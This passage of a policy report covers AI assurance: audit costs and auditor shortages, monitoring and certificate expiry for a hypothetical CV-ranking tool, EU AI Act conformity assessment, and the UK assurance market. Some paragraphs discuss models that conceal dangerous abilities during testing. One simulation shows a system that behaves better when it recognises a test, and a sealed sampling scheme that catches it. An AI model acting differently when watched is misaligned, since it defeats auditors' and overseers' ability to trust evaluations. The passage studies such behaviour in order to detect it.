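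### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

A million dollars is a small expense for the largest developers but could be prohibitive for a start-up. Desai warns that smaller firms might be unable to take part, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some might drop a product if they had to pay for even a low-level audit. If audits are voluntary, careful companies also bear a cost that careless rivals avoid. Matching the level of assurance to the risk would help, but someone would have to estimate the risk before the audit.

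Developers have good reasons to worry that audits could expose their secrets. Leaked model weights could be very valuable to a competitor, and would let criminals run the model without safeguards. An auditor who works for several developers might also pass ideas from one to another. Other industries handle similar problems by having auditors work on the company's premises, on monitored computers, or by letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material. Software can also let an outsider test a model without the outsider seeing the model or the developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

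These measures protect the company better than the reader, because an auditor with full access may still be unable to publish the detail that supports its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, had about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but it is a government body. Large accounting and certification firms could supply many more people who know how to examine records and internal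 controls, but few of them would know how to draw out a dangerous ability that a model conceals during testing.

Strict independence rules shrink the pool further, because many of the best-qualified people used to work for a frontier developer and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would let such people advise on narrow technical questions, provided they disclose their shares and don't lead the audit. They also suggest training academics, who often have the technical skills and could benefit from the extra income. Because some auditors may turn down the riskiest systems for fear that a developer will sue over a bad report, Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. Six of the world's largest technology companies are due to have hired auditors by 31 December, and these measures won't produce many new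 auditors by then.

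## Evidence from systems in use, and how long a certificate stays true

By the time a frontier developer's first auditor delivers its report, the vendor of the CV-screening tool may be renting a newer model, and employers may be using the tool in ways that neither the developer nor the vendor tested. Someone has to collect evidence from actual use to find out whether either has happened.

### What use reveals

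Logs are the main source of evidence from a system in use. If they record the hiring tool's version and settings, each applicant's rank and what the recruiter did next, the vendor can check whether recruiters shortlist from the top of the ranking, which it could only assume before release. Complaints may expose faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the tool reading a two-column CV in the wrong order. Incident reports describe specific harmful events and, ideally, their causes.

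The vendor measures drift by comparing this month's applicants or scores with those in the original test. This can give an early warning because the vendor doesn't need to know which applicants were qualified. The vendor can also rerun the stored test CVs. If their rankings change, the tool has changed. If the rankings stay the same but employers shortlist fewer women, the cause is more likely to be the applicants or the recruiters.

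A system in use also produces far more cases than a test does. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) considers a system that fails on 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of the total, and on 2% of the rest. An audit of 400 random cases against a 5% failure limit would pass this system 85% of the time. To check the group, the auditor would need about 312 cases from it, which means sampling about 31,200 cases at random. A tool that ranks two million CVs a year handles that many in less than six days, although someone still has to work out who belongs to the group and whether the tool treated them properly.

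This evidence leaves out harm that nobody reports, so a harmful tool can look safe. Suppose one vendor's tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants and 1% of them complain, while another's wrongly rejects 100 and half complain because that vendor tells every applicant how to. The first vendor gets 10 complaints and the second gets 50, so the first tool looks better even though it wrongly rejects ten times as many people. Vendors can reduce the problem by searching for failures, for example by having recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs without seeing the scores.

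A drop in incidents can mislead too. deVadoss points out that if a company switches its system off and gives the work to people, AI incidents fall even if the people cost more than the errors they prevent. Incident figures therefore need to come with the number of cases the system handled and the number it passed to people.

Automatic alarms can miss a real deterioration. In one of deVadoss's simulations, a system's failure rate rose from 2% to 20%, and a statistical alarm went off in every run, after an average of 55 more cases. When the rate rose to just 8%, the alarm went off within the next 1,000 cases in only 45% of runs. The simulation assumed that someone learns of each failure immediately, but an employer may take months to discover a bad hire and usually never learns that it rejected the right person.

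### One certificate over a year

Suppose a certifier confirms in January 2028 that version 5 of the CV tool, which no longer penalises career breaks, meets the nine-tenths ratio when employers in Britain and Ireland use it to fill sales jobs. The measured ratio is 0.94.

In March, the vendor's supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one. The vendor reruns the test CVs and gets a ratio of 0.91, so the certified claim still seems to be true. But the certifier never examined this model, and the only evidence about it is the vendor's own test. The same CV may also get a different score now, and nobody can tell recruiters why. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that people learn over time when to trust a system, and that an update can make what they learned out of date without their noticing. A recruiter who has learned that anyone scoring above 80 deserves an interview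 may be wrong about the new model, even if it is more accurate than the old one.

In June, an engineer adds a line to the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each CV) telling the model to favour recent experience with customers. The model and the code are the same as in May, but applicants returning from career breaks drop down the list again, and the ratio falls to 0.86. The certified claim is now false, and the problem may go unnoticed if the vendor tracks only model versions.

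In October, a hospital group starts using the tool to rank nurses. The software has not changed since September, but the certificate never covered nursing, so it gives the hospital group no evidence about how the tool performs on its applicants. The vendor may not know about the new use unless its logs record job titles.

A certifier that visits once a year might not discover this until the following January, when the tool would have been below the certified ratio for about seven months.

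### The EU AI Act's answer

The EU AI Act deals with change by placing continuing duties on vendors of high-risk systems and setting a test for when they must repeat their assessment. Hiring tools won't count as high-risk until 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to a commentary by the law firm William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

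Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means the vendor must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. The vendor must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the European Commission originally had to set a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, three months before the monitoring duties start to apply to hiring tools.

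Under Article 73, vendors must report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as illegal discrimination by a CV tool. The vendor must report as soon as it establishes that the tool caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The vendor must then investigate, and tell the authorities before changing the tool in any way that could obscure the cause.

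The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of these reports. They may not achieve this in hiring, because a rejected applicant can rarely see a pattern, and discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of outcomes. A vendor that never makes the comparison may have nothing to report. Reporting under Article 73 therefore depends heavily on how well vendors monitor their systems under Article 72.

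A vendor must treat a system as new and assess it again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the vendor did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this test to a very similar tool. A retailer buys software that a vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer then uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, that is probably a substantial modification. Schnurr finds smaller changes harder to classify, including using the tool for all the retailer's jobs, retraining it on the past year's applications, altering its scoring weights or replacing its underlying model.

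All three changes to the CV tool fall in this uncertain area. The new model in March may not need a new assessment if the vendor planned for it in the first one. The prompt change in June, like a change to a scoring weight, can alter the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. The Act doesn't set a nine-tenths ratio, so the vendor would have to judge whether a fall to 0.86 affects compliance with broader requirements, such as those on risk management and accuracy. Whether the new use in October counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the vendor assessed the tool for "sales jobs" or for "recruitment". If it does count, the hospital group may become the legal provider and take on the vendor's duties.

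Vendors therefore have a reason to describe a tool and its future changes broadly at the start. The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. These could limit which later changes a broad description covers.

A vendor that rents its model from another company may not know enough to apply the test. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a list of questions for companies building CV-screening systems. They found that such a company is responsible for the finished system's compliance but may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker, both before and after release.

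### When a changed system is still the same one

The Act's approach assumes that people can tell whether a changed system is still the one the vendor assessed. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act provides only part of a test for this. A substantial modification makes a system legally new, but the Act doesn't set out everything that must stay the same for an updated system to count as the old one. It also has no test for whether two copies in use at the same time are the same system. Some product laws, such as the rules on equivalent medical devices, offer a partial substitute, but none covers hiring tools.

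A regulator might find that the CV tool discriminated at one employer, while forty other employers use the same model with different prompts or buy it from a reseller under another name. With no test for whether copies count as the same system, the regulator would have to decide whether the finding, and any order to fix the tool, applied to them too.

Ferrario proposes treating two systems, or one system at two dates, as the same if they share a function, measurable commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and an overall level of performance on those commitments. Small changes in performance would matter only if they moved the system into a lower band. This would avoid reassessment over trivial changes, but better accuracy could mask worse treatment of women in the overall score. Ferrario wants vendors to declare and justify how they weight each measure, so an auditor could at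 least object. The proposal is conceptual, and Ferrario doesn't present it as a tested compliance procedure.

An employer may find it more useful to ask which parts of the assurance case a change undermines. March's new model and June's prompt both cast doubt on the claims that the tool meets the ratio on test CVs and that employers use the version the vendor tested. October's nursing jobs don't affect those two claims, but they undermine the claims that the test CVs resemble real ones and that recruiters follow the ranking. The vendor could then replace only the evidence that no longer holds.

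Updating one AI system can affect others that use its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risks of surgery and another uses that estimate to determine when to raise an alarm about a patient. An update, which the maker had planned for, makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Although nobody has changed the second system, it may now perform worse because it receives scores unlike those in its own tests.

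An AI agent can also change without an update. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adaptation that the provider tested and documented from continued training after release and from unplanned drift, which can happen as an agent accumulates memories. For example, a CV-ranking agent that remembered whom each recruiter chose might gradually copy that recruiter's prejudices. The EU's general guidance on product rules has a test for software changes, but it was designed for separate updates, and this agent would have none to examine.

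Nannini and colleagues recommend saving the agent's memory, available tools and rules at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it if the difference passes a threshold. Without such records, the vendor can't distinguish a lasting change from the normal variation in an agent's answers. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't satisfy the Act if nobody can trace its drift. This is a strict reading, but it's hard to see how a vendor could show continuing compliance without knowing how its agent had changed.

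### Keeping the evidence current

In many companies, the evidence about a release is in slides and reports written months earlier. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating this evidence automatically in OSCAL, a format from NIST. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, already requires OSCAL, but there is no such requirement for AI.

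In their prototype, a compliance officer writes each requirement as a measurement and a threshold. When an engineer trains a model, the software takes the measurements, records digital fingerprints of the data and the finished model, and saves everything in a file that other programs can check. It can also stop the process if a result fails. The researchers tried it on a medical imaging system and on a credit-scoring model built from 1,000 German loan records. The ratio between age groups in the loan data was 0.286, below the 0.50 minimum, so the software recorded a failure and opened a task to fix it.

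A standard format doesn't guarantee correct figures. The researchers' results list the ratio between men and women in the loan data as 0.818, which passes the 0.80 minimum, but their breakdown by sex gives 0.787, which would fail. The prototype also leaves out monitoring after release. A vendor that rents its model can't fingerprint the model file, which it never receives, but it could still fingerprint its own prompts, and that would have revealed the change in June.

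Testing again after every release makes it more likely that a bad version will eventually pass by luck. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of testing in which the unacceptable versions had a failure rate exactly at the 5% limit. With the same standard of proof every time, at least one of them passed in 23% of the simulations. Demanding stronger proof each round cut this to 1%, but then only 21% of the acceptable versions passed.

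Repeat tests on real cases can catch systems that behave better when they recognise a test. In deVadoss's scheme, an auditor randomly chooses which future cases to check and publishes the choice in a sealed digital form that nobody can read early or alter later. The auditor opens it after the system has handled the cases. In a simulation, a system with a true failure rate of 6% recognised every ordinary test and failed less often during those tests. With the maximum failure rate set at 5%, it passed 74% of the time under ordinary testing and 0.2% of the time under the sealed scheme. The scheme needs someone independent to judge each outcome, which for CVs would be slow and open to dispute.

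The same paper proposes that every conclusion should have an expiry date and conditions that end it sooner. For the CV tool, it might read:

> With the model, prompts and settings listed here, version 5 of the tool shortlists qualified women for sales jobs in Britain and Ireland at no less than 90% of the rate for qualified men. This conclusion expires on 30 June 2028, or sooner if any listed item changes or monitoring shows a figure below 90%. After it expires, recruiters must read CVs without the tool's ranking.

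This conclusion would have lapsed in March, and the hospital group could have seen in October that it didn't cover nurses. deVadoss contrasts it with the EU Act's assessment, which has no stated level of confidence and no expiry date. The criticism about expiry is slightly too broad, because certificates from notified bodies do have a maximum term. But vendors of hiring tools assess themselves, so they don't receive these certificates.

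A standard US airworthiness certificate remains valid only while the aircraft's maintenance follows the rules. The arrangements in use for AI are looser. AIUC-1, a private American certificate for AI agents, requires repeat testing, but automatic expiry of the kind deVadoss describes is still a proposal and has been tried only on simulated data.

If every change ended a certificate, vendors might put off fixing faults. To avoid this with medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers set out in advance which changes they expect to make and how they will test and control them. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest this approach as a parallel. With a similar plan, the CV vendor could have replaced its model in March without losing the certificate, provided the new model passed an agreed test. The EU Act's exception for planned changes makes such a plan possible for hiring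 tools, but employers would have little reason to trust an updated tool if the plan listed changes without tests and pass marks.

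## The European Union: conformity assessment and the CE mark

In the EU, a vendor would include a plan for future changes in the file it must complete before selling a high-risk AI system. The vendor must check the system against the EU AI Act, sign a declaration that it complies, and add a CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles. Vendors of most high-risk systems, including the CV-ranking tool, will do this themselves. An employer who sees a CE mark on the tool will know that the vendor has declared it compliant, but not whether anyone else has checked it.

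### From requirements to registration

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk rules because they do only a narrow or preparatory task, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The CV tool is therefore not exempt, because ranking applicants by how well they would do a job is profiling.

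Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself.

| Article | What the CV vendor has to do |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify how the tool could harm people's health, safety or rights, reduce those risks and test the result |
| 10, data | Use relevant and representative data, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination |
| 11, documentation | Write a technical file before the tool goes on sale and keep it up to date |
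| 12, logging | Build the tool so that it records events automatically |
| 13, information for users | Tell employers what the tool is for, how accurate it is and where it may fail |
| 14, human oversight | Make it possible for recruiters to understand, override and stop the tool |
| 15, performance | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

None of these articles sets a pass mark, so the vendor has to decide what accuracy is "appropriate" for ranking sales applicants and be ready to defend the figure.

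Article 17 requires the company itself to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk, monitoring after release, incident reporting and dealing with the authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act, lets all small and medium-sized companies meet this duty in a simplified way, which previously only the very smallest could do.

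The technical file must cover the points in Annex IV. For the CV tool, these include the main design choices, where the training data came from, how recruiters can intervene, signed and dated test reports, any changes planned in advance, the standards the vendor followed, and the plan for monitoring the tool in use. This is much of the evidence an assurance case would need. Annex IV doesn't require an argument connecting the evidence, though a vendor could add one.

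The vendor then carries out the assessment under Article 43 and signs the declaration of conformity. It must keep the declaration and the file for ten years after the tool goes on sale. Because the tool is software, the CE mark can be digital. The vendor also registers the tool in a public EU database. The entry includes the tool's purpose, the declaration and the instructions for use, so a rejected applicant could look up how accurate the vendor says the tool is. The test reports behind that figure stay with the vendor unless an authority asks for them.

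A vendor can't reduce its work by defining the tool narrowly in the file and advertising it broadly. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended law, a system's "intended purpose" also depends on sales materials and statements. If the vendor's website recommends the tool for hiring nurses, the assessment has to cover nursing.

### Who carries out the assessment

The vendor of the CV tool follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The vendor checks its quality management system against Article 17, checks the technical file against the requirements for the system, and confirms that its development process and planned monitoring match the file. The procedure involves no outside assessor and produces no certificate.

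Biometric systems may need outside assessment. Suppose a company sells cameras that identify people in a railway station by comparing their faces with a database. The company may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the European Commission's substitutes for them, that cover the requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an assessor that an EU member state has designated for this work.

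Under Annex VII, the notified body audits the company's quality management system and examines the technical file. It gets access to the training, validation and test data, and runs its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the company's. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can ask for access to the model, including its parameters. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has to examine considerably less. When the system is meant for police or immigration authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body.

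As a result, the delay in standards currently makes the rules for biometric systems stricter. While there is no complete set of standards, the camera company needs a notified body. Once there is one, the company may assess itself if it follows the full set, like the CV vendor.

AI in a regulated product is assessed under the procedure set by that product's law. The manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI to find tumours would go to its usual notified body, which would check the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. The product procedure still applies if the AI also appears in Annex III. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that putting high-risk AI into a product doesn't automatically require a notified body. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product law allows it. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product rules that protect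 people at least as well can apply in place of the AI Act's requirements.

| | CV-ranking tool | Face-recognition cameras | AI in a medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The vendor | A notified body, unless the company has fully applied suitable standards | The device's notified body |
| Longest certificate | None issued | Four years | Five years |
| Rules apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

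Article 44 sets the certificate terms. A notified body can renew a certificate for the same maximum period after a new assessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the company fixes the problem by a set deadline. The company must also tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance. A substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the certificate has not expired.

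### Why the dates moved

The rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, which Parliament and Council signed on 8 July 2026, delayed the first date by sixteen months and the second by twelve. It became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), published on 24 July, nine days before the first set of rules would have applied. The rules cover a tool already on sale when they start to apply only if its design later changes significantly, so vendors have some reason to launch early.

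According to the European Parliament and Council, compliance became more burdensome than legislators expected mainly because standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act depends on.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that in May 2023 the Commission requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards organisations. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says compliance was postponed partly to let companies see the standards and accompanying guidance first.

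### One cited standard and several drafts

A European standard gains legal force only when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. A company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The law firm CMS points out that this presumption is rebuttable. An authority can still ask questions, but the authority must show that something is wrong.

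EN 18286 is so far the only standard the Commission has cited for the AI Act. It contains requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI, in any sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October. Articles written before then describe it as awaiting citation.

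A CV vendor that follows EN 18286 can therefore presume that its quality management system complies with Article 17. The presumption comes from following the standard, so the vendor doesn't need a certificate. But it gets no presumption that its data are representative or its rankings accurate, and an employer is likely to care more about the data and rankings than about the quality management system.

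The standards for those requirements are unfinished. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from Slovenia's standards body, SIST, shows that the risk management standard was still a draft in July. CEN-CENELEC sent its draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months late, and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. Its draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, reached the same stage about eight months late and should appear in January 2027.

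EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. At that speed, a logging standard published on time would give vendors a presumption of conformity from roughly the start of September 2027, three months before the rules apply to hiring tools. That leaves little time to change how a product records its work. If the standard is delayed again by as long as it already has been, vendors will have to comply without it.

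Vendors can comply without a standard, since following one is voluntary, but each would have to work out for itself what the law requires and persuade an authority that it was right. If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", and following these gives the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. A system that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its Cyber Resilience Act declaration covers them.

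The people who write these standards will decide much of what the Act means in practice, including how a vendor should look for bias and what it has to record. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how open and inclusive that work is and asked the Commission for more openness, in a request announced on 27 November (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Access to finished standards is also contentious, because standards bodies normally sell them. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about toy safety, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to release the ones in dispute.

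### Why ISO/IEC 42001 isn't enough

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by adamleonsmith on the draft of the new standard, reports that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act.

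BSI (2026) compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. Neither standard covers a strategy for complying with the Act, the reporting of serious incidents, or communication with authorities and notified bodies. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on data, but these are optional. Its monitoring rules cover the organisation's performance, whereas the Act requires the vendor to monitor each system on the market.

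For example, a certified vendor might have a good procedure for handling employers' complaints but no procedure for telling a national authority that the tool had discriminated. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could accept this gap, but it would breach Article 17. Much of the vendor's existing paperwork would still be useful. BSI describes EN 18286 as an additional layer for the AI Act, not a replacement for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI sells certification and training, so it would gain if customers wanted both standards, but the Act does require the things BSI lists as gaps.

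### Accredited assessors and notified bodies

BSI and some other certifiers have obtained accreditation for assessing biometric systems. To issue certificates under the Act, they must still apply to the responsible authority in an EU member state to become notified bodies. If the authority agrees, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the application relied on accreditation and two months if it relied on other evidence. A notified body must also be established in a member state. BSI already assesses medical devices for the EU market through its Dutch company.

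The Commission lists notified bodies in a public database called NANDO, which shows the laws each body may assess products under and the kinds of product it may assess. A customer offered a certificate for a face-recognition system should look there for the certifier's name, because an accreditation certificate on the certifier's website isn't a substitute.

Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, has warned about the timing, because its members have already experienced similar delays. The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017, but the first notified body under them was designated only in January 2019. By 2023 there were still too few assessors for the work, and the EU let many older devices stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028. If AI assessment faces the same shortage, a company could have a finished product and nobody available to assess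 it.

To speed things up, the Digital Omnibus will let certifiers apply once to work under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law has a suitable procedure. Under certain conditions, certifiers already notified under product laws may also assess high-risk AI for 18 months after the amendments took effect. That period ends in early 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products apply. It will help manufacturers who want an early assessment, but certifiers that want to continue assessing high-risk AI will need their own designation under the AI Act by the time it ends.

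### Voluntary certificates and the code for general-purpose models

Vendors who want an outside assessment before the rules apply can buy a private certificate. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, offers one called TRUSTED AI, which it developed with Johannes Kepler University in Linz. The certificate's criteria cover software development, data handling, and model performance.

Bernhard Nessler, Thomas Doms and Sepp Hochreiter, who are connected with that work, explained the approach in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023). They argue that an assessor should define exactly where a system will be used, set minimum performance levels according to the risk, and test the system on a random sample of independent cases from that use. An assessor of the CV tool would have to say which jobs and countries it was for and draw test CVs from real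 applicants for those jobs in those countries. The Act's internal control procedure doesn't prescribe anything this specific.

An employer would learn more about the rankings from a certificate based on tests like these than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But the test-based certificate would have no special status under the Act. The vendor would still have to do its own assessment of the tool and sign the declaration, and an authority could decide how much weight to give the certificate.

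The CV vendor may also rent its model from a company that the Act regulates separately, as a provider of a general-purpose model. These models don't get a CE mark. Instead, the Commission points their makers to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it commit, with some exceptions, to having independent outsiders evaluate those models.

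European Parliament Research notes that the Commission presents the general-purpose AI code of practice as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't yet asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models. A model's maker can use the code to show how it meets its own duties, but a vendor that builds a CV-screening tool on the model can't use the maker's signing of the code to show that the tool ranks applicants fairly.

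### Is self-assessment good enough?

The obvious objection is that the people who decide whether the CV tool is fit for sale also want to sell it. They choose the test CVs, the measure of fairness and the pass mark. The researchers who assessed their own emotion-recognition system accepted its weak results for older people, even though they had nothing to sell. A vendor with a launch date could likewise accept weak results for older applicants, and no outsider would find out before employers started using the tool.

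Vendors can still be punished later. The national authorities that police products on sale can demand the technical file and the data, and in some circumstances the source code. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The risk of punishment should deter vendors from inventing test results. Authorities are less likely to catch a vendor that used the wrong CVs in good faith, because they need a reason to request its file and rejected applicants can rarely give them one.

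The main argument for self-assessment is that there aren't enough competent assessors. The Act's preamble says that certifiers' experience is in product safety and that AI poses different risks, so outside assessment should be limited "at least in an initial phase". Experience with medical devices supports this. If every hiring tool, credit-scoring system and exam-marking program had needed assessment by a notified body from the start, many would have had to wait, including some that were safer than what they would have replaced.

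Self-assessment is harder to defend as a permanent arrangement. Certifiers won't train many people to assess hiring tools if no law requires the work, so the shortage of assessors could continue indefinitely. The Act lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to hiring and the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. To judge how well self-assessment prevents harm, the Commission would need to compare vendors' own results with independent tests of the same tools. The assessment procedure doesn't produce that comparison, so authorities would have to commission it, perhaps by retesting a random sample of registered tools each year.

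Sending every tool to a notified body now would also solve less than it appears to. Notified bodies depend on fees from the vendors they assess, and one approved the quality system of PIP, the French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Without agreed pass marks, one body might accept the CV tool's ratio of 0.86 while another rejected it. Finishing the standards on data and accuracy should come first, provided they contain tests an outsider can repeat.

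The EU already requires the largest online platforms to pay for independent audits under the Digital Services Act, so it doesn't object to compulsory outside checks in general. Without waiting for the Commission to extend these checks to hiring, a large employer could make an independent test on its own past applicants a condition of buying the CV tool, but a small firm hiring two sales assistants will probably have to rely on the vendor's declaration.

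## The United Kingdom: a market in assurance services

Britain has no general AI law, so an employer who wants independent evidence about the CV tool usually has to ask for it and find someone to pay for it. Regulators apply existing laws to AI in their own fields, such as equality law in hiring. The government has tried to build up an industry of firms that companies can hire to check AI systems, rather than requiring vendors to have their systems checked. It expects businesses to use more AI if they can find out which systems to trust, and it hopes British assurance firms will sell their services abroad.

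In 2024, according to DSIT, ministers planned to supplement the market with binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the government wanted an international agreement on safeguards before any dedicated AI law, and hoped to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to secure that agreement. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that in October the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

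### The size of the market

DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance in the UK: 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists and 33 businesses with in-house assurance. They employed about 12,600 people and had a gross value added (the value of their output minus the goods and services used to produce it) of £1.01 billion. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, which DSIT commissioned to measure the market and its barriers, is the source of the estimate. The count includes firms that sell training and advice, but not universities or charities.

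An employer who wants an independent test of the CV tool would have far fewer than 524 firms to choose from. Developers are the largest group, and the specialists account for only £0.36 billion of the total. The UK government acknowledges in its 2025 roadmap that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. It also says that the 2024 research found 161 UK-based assurance firms, but doesn't explain how that fits with 524. Some of the difference may be foreign firms that sell in Britain.

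DSIT first projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035, assuming that it would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years. That projection implies growth of about 18.5% a year. The roadmap raised the figure to £18.8 billion "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", but doesn't show the calculation. Reaching it would require average growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, and would make assurance worth more than Britain's whole AI sector was in 2024, which the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts at £11.8 billion. The AI sector doubled in the year to 2024, so such growth isn't impossible, but the higher figure is best read as an ambition.

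### Four obstacles

The roadmap lists four things that hold the market back. One is quality, because customers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. The government cites a study by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed used, recommended or mentioned measurements that could lead to harm. The 38% may overstate the problem, because it includes tools that only mention such measurements.

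AI assurance skills are also in short supply. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that auditors need to judge an AI system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Assurance firms mostly train their own staff, since outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. People who want to become AI auditors have no clear way to start.

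The third obstacle is access to information. To assess the CV tool, an auditor might want its training data, sample rankings, the model's parameters, records of updates and the vendor's governance documents. The vendor may worry about giving away secrets, or may not know what the auditor needs and hand over too much. If the employer is paying for the audit, the vendor may also see little reason to cooperate. The government's first step was to have someone map the information each kind of assurance requires, as a basis for later guidelines. That could make negotiations easier, but it doesn't give auditors a right to the information.

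The last obstacle is the difficulty of innovating. Assurance firms can rarely watch developers build new models, so it is hard to prepare tests for those models. The government also says that market incentives to invest in this work are weak. It therefore promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round due to open in spring 2026. An earlier competition gave just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias audits in recruitment and other fields.

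### Why the government started with people

The government preferred to begin vouching for assurers by certifying individuals, rather than by certifying methods or accrediting firms. It put off the other two mostly because the necessary standards were missing.

Certifying a method would mean checking, for example, that a firm uses the same sound procedure for every bias audit. But assurance firms combine methods differently for each client, and good practice is still changing. A certified firm might keep using an outdated procedure to avoid going through certification again. The government also worried that a quality mark would lead people to think experts agree on how to audit AI when they don't. Cost was another concern. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, took six months to a year on average, and the price kept many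 companies out.

Requirements for accrediting whole firms would have to fit all of them, even though one firm may review policies while another tests chatbots by attacking them. The government thought the most practical near-term version would be accredited certification of an assurance firm's own management system. A customer would then know that the firm was well run, but might not know whether its bias tests were any good.

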